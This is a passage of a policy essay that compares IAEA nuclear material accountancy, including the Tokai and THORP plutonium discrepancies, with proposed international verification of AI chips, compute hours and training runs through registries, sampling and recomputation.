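A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out a state making a bomb. The amount allows for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
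|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

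The goals have two parts. Inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody has taken a significant quantity over a whole accounting period, and they should detect a sudden removal within the time in the last column. The first part counts as missed if inspectors leave any required check unfinished, according to a paper by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, published by the American think tank FDD (2017).

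Critics consider both the quantities and the times too generous. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides about the agency, a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, less than the month the IAEA allows itself. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 3 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill.

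Monthly reports alone can't meet the shortest detection-time goal, because a transfer on the first day of a month may not reach the agency's records for 60 days. Inspectors therefore have to visit between reports.

### Telling a loss from an error

The calculation at the center of the system is simple:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the closing count finds 560 kg, the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg, which is five significant quantities.

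A nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) may not be alarming. When material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, operators can count them, and MUF should be exactly zero. With liquids and powders, each measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the equipment. A plant can therefore have a positive MUF without losing anything, or a negative MUF, which means it measured more material than its records show.

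Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, the typical size of the error in the whole balance. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium at a reprocessing plant. If the plant balances its books once a year, the standard error is 80 kg, so a MUF of 40 kg is well within the normal range.

To decide when a MUF is too large, the agency must accept some false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm level is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. An honest plant would exceed it by chance one year in twenty. But if someone had taken exactly 132 kg, the measured figure would be as likely to fall below the alarm level as above it, so the test would detect the loss only half the time. To be detectable 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

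(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If someone took just one, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached nearly the same result in 1990. Miller calculated that accountancy at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least 246 kg. He used the same formula and the same 1%, and his smaller figure implies that he assumed the plant would handle about 7,500 kg a year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, and an anti-plutonium group published Miller's paper, but the IAEA also used this formula and for a time based its goals for large plants on what their measurements could detect. Lyman did not find that relaxed standard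 in the agency's 1991 criteria or its 2001 glossary.

Lyman also thinks that, since the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency should tolerate more false alarms, as airports do. That would hardly help at a plant this large, where even with a false-alarm rate of 50%, the yearly balance would detect the loss of 8 kg only 54% of the time. More accurate measurements or smaller balances would help much more.

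The main problem is scale. With an error of 1%, accountancy can reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium only if a plant handles no more than about 240 kg between inventories. Accountancy alone can therefore meet the goal at a small plant but not at a commercial one.

Lyman takes the unchanged 1% figure as evidence that measurements have barely improved since 1990. The figure is still in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, but the agency set it in the 1970s based on plants then operating, so newer plants may be able to measure more accurately. Figures from Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese anti-nuclear group, hint at this. They show a MUF of about 1.3 kg for 2007 in the part of Rokkasho that separates and stores plutonium, which produced 1,880 kg that year. An error of 1% would typically have given a MUF closer to 19 kg. However, errors can cancel out by chance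 in a single year, and the 1.3 kg does not cover the whole plant.

Outsiders have little other information. When Japan first published figures relevant to MUF, for 2004, it combined them with transfers to waste. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* describes how a member of parliament had to ask for an explanation. The agency has also become less open. According to FDD, its yearly report for 2015 no longer gave information on how often inspectors met their goals.

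### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan had two large discrepancies at Tokai, its main center for plutonium research. The first was at a plant that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, a government-funded corporation called PNC, noticed that a lot of powder was staying in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. PNC and the American laboratory at Los Alamos built an instrument to measure this powder in place, but its readings were uncertain by about 15%.

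By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The instrument's 15% uncertainty on that amount was about 10 kg, so it could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if all the missing plutonium seemed to be in the glove boxes. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, revealed the shortfall in May 1994. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) described the shortfall as enough for nine bombs and reported that the institute wanted the plant shut down.

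Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium was dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). PNC closed the plant, cleaned out the old boxes and installed new ones at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than a significant quantity.

The second discrepancy took much longer to emerge. Tokai's reprocessing plant opened in 1977, and in January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). This was a difference between shipper and receiver, meaning that the plant had measured less plutonium in the fuel it received than reactor operators had estimated was in the fuel they sent.

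UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the IAEA blamed past measurements of waste and remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. The IAEA and Japan had agreed to sample the liquid waste in 1996, seven years before the announcement.

In April the government cut the shortfall to 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the earlier figure, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman gives the explanation for the other 147 kg:

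| Where the plutonium went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decay into another element, americium | 29 kg |
| Metal casings of the spent fuel | 12 kg |

Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure and the fuel's original contents were estimates. The remaining 59 kg is about 0.9% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted. A small error that always went in the same direction could explain it, but the numbers alone would also fit the loss of seven significant quantities. The IAEA also had its own measurements, which the corrected figures were expected to match.

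Nobody found that plutonium had left Tokai in either case, so the operators were probably honest and their measurements bad. The cases are still discouraging, because a state that had taken the plutonium could have offered the same explanations and gained the same delay. Under the IAEA agreement, the agency's board can report a state without proof of diversion if inspectors can't verify that none has happened. Lyman thinks the agency has been too reluctant to treat unexplained discrepancies as violations.

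The agreement encourages caution by requiring the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic development or interfering unduly in its plants. Nuclear Policy 101 argues that inspections are designed around the needs of the nuclear industry. Cutting open a production line is a serious interference when dust is the most likely explanation for missing material.

### The leak at THORP

Europe's plutonium plants have not done much better. Euratom, which inspects nuclear sites for the European Union, found an unacceptable MUF at Cadarache in France in 2002 and took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. In February 2005 an audit of Sellafield, in England, reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, BNFL, said nothing had left the site and called the accounting at THORP, its large reprocessing plant there, the most advanced in the world.

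Three months later the public learned that THORP had been leaking. A pipe feeding one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material had broken, and 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel had escaped inside the plant. It contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The leak had begun about eight months before anyone noticed an anomaly in March 2005, and BNFL took another month to confirm the cause. Even the eight-month delay is far longer than the IAEA's goals for plutonium.

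Accountancy did better than the plant's safety equipment, some of which was broken. The department that kept the nuclear accounts gave the first warning, after noticing an unusual difference between the amount of plutonium that should have arrived and the amount the plant measured. But Lyman found no sign that Euratom's inspectors, who had their own access to the plant's data, noticed it any earlier.

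The THORP leak is an imperfect test of a system meant to catch thieves. People carrying plutonium out of a building might have set off detectors or appeared on camera, whereas the leaked liquid never left the plant. But someone trying to divert plutonium would also have falsified measurements to hide the loss. Nobody at THORP was doing that, and the accountants still needed eight months to notice that 190 kg was going missing.

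### Balancing the books more often

The error grows with the amount of material in each balance, so the obvious remedy is to balance more often. Under this approach, called near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps continuous records of what is in each tank and gives the agency nearly current data.

If the imaginary plant works 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg of plutonium a week, and a 1% error is 1.6 kg. Fifty tests a year at a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce two or three false alarms, so the agency would need a lower rate for each test. With a weekly rate of 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm over the year is again about 5%, and the agency would have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 7.6 kg, which just meets the goal. Miller also calculated that weekly inventories would make the sudden loss of one significant quantity detectable at a large plant.

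Weekly inventories are impractical, though, because stopping the plant, cleaning the equipment and measuring everything takes about a week. The operator instead has to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. If the plant usually holds 100 kg and the operator can estimate that to within 5%, the error in the opening and closing stocks is much larger than the error in the weekly flow. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect then rises from 7.6 kg to about 34 kg.

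Slow diversion is harder to detect. Someone who took 160 g a week would have 8 kg by the end of the year, and no weekly balance would look unusual. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, since random errors partly cancel, but after 50 weeks they could still reliably detect only a loss of about 37 kg or more. Systematic errors, such as those from a scale that always reads 1% too high, don't cancel, so adding up the results doesn't reduce them.

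BNFL and Euratom officials had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational in 2001, a claim Lyman calls a bluff. After the leak, BNFL's own review concluded that its accounts were not designed to track material that quickly and recommended a new tracking system.

### Seals, cameras and cooperation

After an inspector measures a can of plutonium, a seal on the lid and a camera in the storeroom can show that nobody has opened or moved it. At the next visit, the inspector can check the seal and the images instead of measuring the plutonium again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Seals and cameras make monthly checks practical and can reveal a sudden removal that would be hidden by the measurement error in a yearly balance.

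Some seals are simple, numbered devices that inspectors replace after use. Others contain a battery and electronics that continuously check a loop of optical fiber, record each opening and protect the record with cryptography. Inspectors can read some of these remotely. Where plutonium is difficult to measure, the agency normally uses two independent devices, so that it doesn't lose track of the material if one fails.

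A seal can't stop anyone from opening a container, and it doesn't measure how much is inside. A broken seal or a gap in the video may be an accident, so the agency has to measure the material to check for diversion, and those measurements are subject to the limits of accountancy. Seals also suit finished cans in a store much better than liquid in a working plant, where the plutonium has to keep moving. None of these devices can monitor a facility that the agency doesn't know about, a gap that the IAEA acknowledges became obvious when Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered.

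Rokkasho was in start-up testing in 2005. It was then the most ambitious attempt to combine all these methods, and the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection. A multinational team had worked on its safeguards since the early 1990s, but Lyman found no published claim that the system could meet the agency's detection goals there. To save money, the agency agreed to share an on-site laboratory with the operator, which makes tampering with samples a greater concern.

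The team thought the most important reason for its success was full cooperation among the agency, Japan and the operator. Lyman concludes that even the best system would probably fail against a hostile state. A state could weaken it without expelling inspectors. PNC delayed a direct measurement at the Tokai fuel plant by objecting to cutting open its equipment.

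## Whether chips and computing time can be accounted for like plutonium

Most of the uncertainty at Tokai and THORP came from measuring liquids and powders. AI chips are separate items with serial numbers, so accounting for them is more like counting fuel assemblies, where the material unaccounted for should be exactly zero. Accounting for their computing time is harder because nobody can store or weigh it. A registry needs to account for both the chips and their computing time to rule out an undeclared run.

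### Following a chip from the factory

The material balance used for plutonium works for chips without any change. If a data center starts the year with 80,000 chips, receives 30,000 and ships out 10,000, it should have 100,000. If inspectors find 97,000, then 3,000 are missing, and the owner can't attribute the loss to residue left in equipment, as a plutonium plant could.

To check what a site has received, states would have to track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each new AI chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. The sender and receiver would each record every handover, and inspectors could compare the two records, as the IAEA does for plutonium shipped between plants.

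Inspectors would need to watch only a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the fast memory that AI chips use, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each model of chip uses a known amount of fast memory, so inspectors could also compare the number of finished chips with the memory makers' sales. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. If that changed, they expect such a factory would be easier to find than a hidden data center.

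Ansari warns that manufacturing may not stay this concentrated long enough for engineers to develop verification hardware. China's own production has not reduced that concentration much so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's chips would still worry an American verifier out of proportion to their number, because Washington can see less of a Chinese supplier's records than of TSMC's.

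None of this covers chips sold before the agreement. Each state would have to declare those itself, as states do in their first report to the IAEA. The stock is growing so fast that tracked chips would soon outnumber them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. But the older chips would still exist, and with a fixed threshold, their number would matter more than their share.

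### Counting by sample

Inspectors could check a random sample rather than every chip, using the IAEA's sampling formula with chips in place of cans. If an owner has removed 1,000 of the 100,000 chips listed at a site, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

The method works even better for a whole country. Suppose a state lists 2 million chips and has secretly removed 32,000. A random sample of about 190 from the national list would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors would have to visit many sites to check the sample, and move quickly enough to prevent anyone from moving chips from one site to the next ahead of them.

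A serial number on a label doesn't prove the chip is there. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people over servers that allegedly went to China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of replica servers with transferred serial-number labels to pass inspections, including a Commerce Department audit. Inspectors therefore need to check the chip itself, either by having it authenticate its identity (attestation) or by running a short test calculation on it.

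### Checking the world's stock

Inspecting a sample of listed chips can reveal that some are missing, but it can't reveal chips that were never listed. To detect those, a verifier needs to know how many chips exist.

Using figures from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten write that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, and that the large data centers it had identified held 15%. The unit is wrong because the source of the ownership figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips must be lower.

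At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The table uses that number to show how many such runs different parts of the stock could support at once.

| Part of the world's stock, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Simultaneous 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stock | 20.2 million | 630 |
| Traced to a company | 15.7 million | 490 |
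| In identified data centers | 3 million | 95 |
| Attributed to China, no company identified | 1.1 million | 35 |
| Other small or unknown owners | 3.4 million | 105 |
| An error of 1% | 202,000 | 6 |

An accounting error of 1% could hide six training runs at once, or about 25 in a year, though an error that small would usually be considered good.

The low share in identified data centers is less alarming than it looks, because Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used public sources such as permits and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search could trace much of the 4.5 million without a named owner, leaving perhaps a million. Concentrated ownership would also help. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, so their records would cover most of it.

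The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 2026 sales keep to that rate, the world will end the year with more than 50 million H100-equivalents, and a 1% accounting error would hide about 16 simultaneous runs. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, one of the largest sellers, delivered 2 million H100-equivalents of the processors it helps make for Google.

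Outsiders can't account for chips to anywhere near 1%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales, so its researchers estimate them from revenue, prices and press reports. Most of their 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The estimates also include chips that owners have retired and some that have been delivered but not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the researchers removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, which they had counted by mistake because they hadn't subtracted Oracle's chips from a category called "Other". That is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for in total.

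These errors come from having to guess at private sales. TSMC and Nvidia know how many chips they shipped. If the registry obtained their records, it could count new chips almost exactly, and most of the remaining uncertainty would be about where the chips went afterwards.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3% of the world's stock, a third of China's computing power, and enough for 20 of the 90-day runs at once.

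Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled computing power in two ways. First, it added up alleged cases of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists catch about a quarter of all smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each probably sells and got 700,000.

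Two earlier estimates are similar after adjusting for period and unit. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the smuggling at 140,000 physical chips in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

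One alleged case looks like a failed material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia listed only about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 missing processors equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, American and Singaporean officials are examining whether Megaspeed passed chips to China, while Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. The missing processors might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. An inspector with a right of entry could settle the question by checking for the processors in person.

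Customs records show another gap, of the kind the IAEA calls a shipper-receiver difference. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is a lead for investigators but not proof, because trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how countries treat goods in transit. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, partly through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities.

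Smuggled chips would be a problem from the first day of a registry. To make a complete declaration, Beijing would have to list hundreds of thousands of chips that arrived in violation of American law. If Washington would use the list to demand the chips back or prosecute the sellers, Beijing would have a good reason to leave them out. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. That would be politically painful in Washington, but without it the registry would start with enough undeclared chips for about 20 training runs.

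### Accounting for chip-hours

Once a chip is on the list and in its place, the verifier still has to find out what it is doing. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the verifier checks the operator's logs to confirm that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

unexplained hours = chips × hours in the period − confirmed work − confirmed idle time

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much computing an operator has and how it divides that between training and serving users. The most detailed recent scheme for doing so is by Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, who want to slow AI development by moving chips from research to customers. Like Lifland, they would have companies publish how they use their computing. Their scheme has four steps:

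1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type, dates and user. A research job also needs its code and data, and a record of any other jobs it started.
2. The company converts all the hours to one unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. It also estimates idle time, such as spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that nobody has switched on.
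3. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals, its likely error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't advance AI capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its computing for research that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers, leaves 7% idle, and uses the rest for smaller categories. They argue that the basic scheme wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They reached the 6% figure by argument, not by measuring it in an audit.

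An error of 6% of total computing is small enough for checking whether a company has slowed its capabilities research. If a company promised to cut that research from 66% of its computing to 20%, and the true figure was 26%, it would still have slowed down a great deal. A registry with a fixed threshold needs more precision, because 6% of a year's computing at a single site with 100,000 H100s is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just short of a run that would need an entry.

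Larger sites make this worse. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since. At a site with a million, 6% is enough for seven undeclared runs a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is enough for 13 runs a year.

A run hidden inside such an error, using 6,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site (6%), would take 16 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and by then the model would probably be well behind the frontier. The danger grows if a state can combine a few percent of the chips from many sites. Publishing every two weeks would help inspectors notice a sudden diversion, but not one that stays within the error every time. Weekly balances at a plutonium plant have the same weakness.

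One reason computing time is harder to account for than plutonium is that it leaves no stock to recount. At the Tokai fuel plant, the operator could cut open the glove boxes years later and measure the plutonium inside. If a chip's logs are false or missing, inspectors can't measure its past work directly and have to rely on other traces, such as electricity records and saved copies of the model.

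Idle time is especially hard to verify because it leaves almost no traces, even when the owner is honest. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of computing time is idle. On 100,000 chips, that is 61 million chip-hours a year, nearly enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A strict verifier would treat idle hours as unexplained unless inspectors had seen that the chips were off.

However, much computing time is recorded by two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a cloud company's bills should match the developer's log. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so someone would have to combine their records. Dean and Larsen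 also worry about computing that a company uses outside its own accounts, and a chip list that covers every owner would make this harder to hide.

One proposal is to publish the results where lying has legal consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial filings. Its proponents expect executives to check their own companies more carefully if a false report could put them in legal trouble. Legal penalties would not deter a lie that the company's own government had ordered, so a registry between rival states would need auditors whom both states trusted.

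Such auditors could fairly easily select a log entry from a disguised run. If the run took up 6% of a site's chip-hours and they drew 30 entries at random, weighted by chip-hours, they would have an 84% chance of drawing at least one entry from it. They would then have to recognize that the entry was disguised, and the owner would have prepared an innocent description.

### A significant quantity of computing

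The IAEA can set inspection goals because it has defined a significant quantity of plutonium. A registry would need a similar figure, most naturally in chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours, and half of that, 35 million, seems a reasonable significant quantity, in line with the half-threshold that Baker and colleagues suggest for each location.

The number of missing chips that matters then depends on how long they could be gone before anyone noticed:

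| Time between checks | Chips that could do 35 million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 48,000 |
| 90 days | 16,000 |
| One year | 4,000 |

Inspectors have a little more time than this if the chips leave the site, because new chips can take weeks or months to install and bring online, according to Epoch AI. There is no such delay if the chips stay in place and the owner only changes what they run.

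The figure should apply to a whole state, not to each site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training spread over thousands of clusters, each too small to need registering under the 2025 draft treaty. Together they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but the hardware would cost $3.8 billion and the model would be only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scattering chips is expensive, but a state could not rule it out on cost alone.

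The goal is very demanding when applied to whole countries. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly 14.5 million and 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 6% of each country's computing time went unexplained for a year, the United States could hide about 220 significant quantities and China about 30. By comparison, the imaginary reprocessing plant could lose 33 before its yearly balance would reliably show the loss. China would have good reason to demand tighter accounts from the United States than it offered in return, because the country with more chips has more room to hide a run.

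A registry could tighten its accounts without auditing every chip equally. The IAEA treats spent fuel less urgently than separated plutonium because spent fuel is harder to turn into a bomb, and a registry could make a similar distinction. Chips that inspectors have seen switched off would need no further accounting. Light checks would be enough for chips in the small, slowly connected groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest. If 70,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site were in such groups, 6% of the remaining chips' time would be about 16 million chip-hours a year, less than half a significant quantity. The owner could no longer switch the grouped chips back to training whenever it liked.

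The IAEA can keep the same figure for plutonium because the physics of bombs doesn't change. Training methods improve, so a registry would have to lower its figure along with its threshold. Even at the slowest rate in Barnett's range, 35 million chip-hours would have to fall to about 12 million after one year, which is 1.3% of a year's computing time at a site with 100,000 chips.

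## Whether a declared run can be checked by running parts of it again

An auditor who samples a disguised job from a company's logs still has to recognize that it is disguised. The most direct test is recomputation, in which the auditor reruns part of the job with the code and data the developer says it used and checks whether the result is the same. The auditor has to do this without learning the developer's secrets or repeating the whole run.

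### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how rival states could do this. The protocol, whose title refers to a well-known language model, has five steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model that the chip is holding in memory and records a hash of it. The developer stores the copy.
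2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the settings, the training data in order and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the transcript that produced it.
5. The developer loads that transcript into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks it against the filed hashes, reruns randomly chosen segments from one checkpoint to the next, and reports only whether the results agree.

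The snapshots link the transcript to the hardware. Without them, a verifier would know only that the transcript describes a possible run. They also let the protocol test whether a site's declarations are complete, because a hidden run at a declared site would leave hashes on the chips that match no filed transcript.

Recomputation would support more of the specimen entry than any other method. It would confirm the number of weights, the number of tokens and the kind of work done in each stage, so a verifier could calculate the total FLOP without knowing the utilization.

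A developer might present one long run as several short ones, each below the threshold. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that a verifier can regenerate from a short number. In a registry, a run that continued an older model would have to cite that model's entry. Recomputation can't catch a transcript that is accurate but stops early, because every rerun segment would match. Only the snapshots or unexplained chip-hours could reveal the rest of the run.

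Shavit also suggests that developers file hashes of the data and settings before training starts. At that point a developer can't know what weights will come out, so it can't build a false transcript to fit them. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the idea to that kind of training. Reinforcement learning accounts for a quarter of the FLOP in the three-stage example.

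The number of inspections looks manageable at a high threshold. With 10 million H100s in the world, checking about 6,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a month-long run that exceeded a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. A stock of 50 million H100s would need about 30,000 checks a year. For a limit near 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated 232,000 checks a year and 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

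Nobody has demonstrated the protocol. Shavit presented it as a set of open problems, and the hardest is to check transcripts in a way that a state couldn't fool. The chips' logging also has to be trustworthy, and firmware can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt.

### How many pieces to rerun

If a fraction p of the records is false, a check of one random record misses the problem with probability 1 − p. With k independent checks:

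probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider 3,200 checks when 0.1% of records are false. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999 raised to the power 3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier finds at least one about 96% of the time. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a site that files a billion records needs no more checks than one that files a million.

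The cost of those checks depends on how finely the developer divides the run. The table shows it for a 95% chance of detection.

| Share of segments that are false | Segments to rerun | Cost if the run has 10,000 segments | Cost if it has 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.3% of the run | 0.003% |
| 1% | 299 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30% | 0.3% |

Short segments save computing but need more storage, because each one starts from a checkpoint. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 810 gigabytes. Ten thousand checkpoints would take 8,100 terabytes, and a million would take 810,000 terabytes. These figures exclude the working data that training software needs to resume.

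For a registry, the coarse division is probably enough. A developer reporting half the true FLOP for the same finished model would have to falsify much of the transcript, because the steps it reported wouldn't turn each checkpoint into the next. Rerunning a few dozen segments would expose that. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP were divided into 10,000 segments, rerunning 29 of them would take 1,000 H100s a little over a week at the speed assumed earlier.

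The formula holds only if checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, 3,200 checks have an 80% chance of detecting 0.1% misreporting, instead of 96%. The developer must also have filed its hashes before it knew which records the verifier would choose. Shavit counts this order of events as an advantage for the verifier, who can also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

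### Why the results do not quite match

Running part of a training run again rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a training run, the order often depends on which part of the hardware finishes first.

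Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how even a finished model that always picks its most probable next word can give different answers to the same question, including when people run it on their own machines. In training, the differences accumulate because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Under Shavit's scheme, a verifier reruns short segments from saved checkpoints and accepts results that are close enough to the recorded ones. The rule comes from proof of learning, a method developed to show who had trained a model. Other researchers later found ways to build false transcripts that passed its original test. A state checking a rival faces a harder problem, because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on faking a record than it spent on the run.

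A small change to the data might therefore fall within the tolerance and go undetected, as might a fabricated segment designed to give nearly the right result. The more that honest runs of the same segment differ, the more a cheat could hide, so the best remedy is to remove those differences.

Exact repetition is possible but slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that forcing identical results slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown is much worse for one common way of splitting a model among chips, because current software for it loses 64% to 89% of the connection speed when it has to give the same result every time. Cankaya and colleagues say that many systems running finished models already repeat their output exactly when the hardware, software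 and number of requests handled together stay the same. They cite DeepSeek, which has released software that does this for a frontier model.

A developer would have to record all those conditions, and the verifier would need the same type of chip or an exact software imitation of it. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would also have to reproduce the arithmetic of a site with 100,000, which nobody has shown can be done for a frontier run.

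### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

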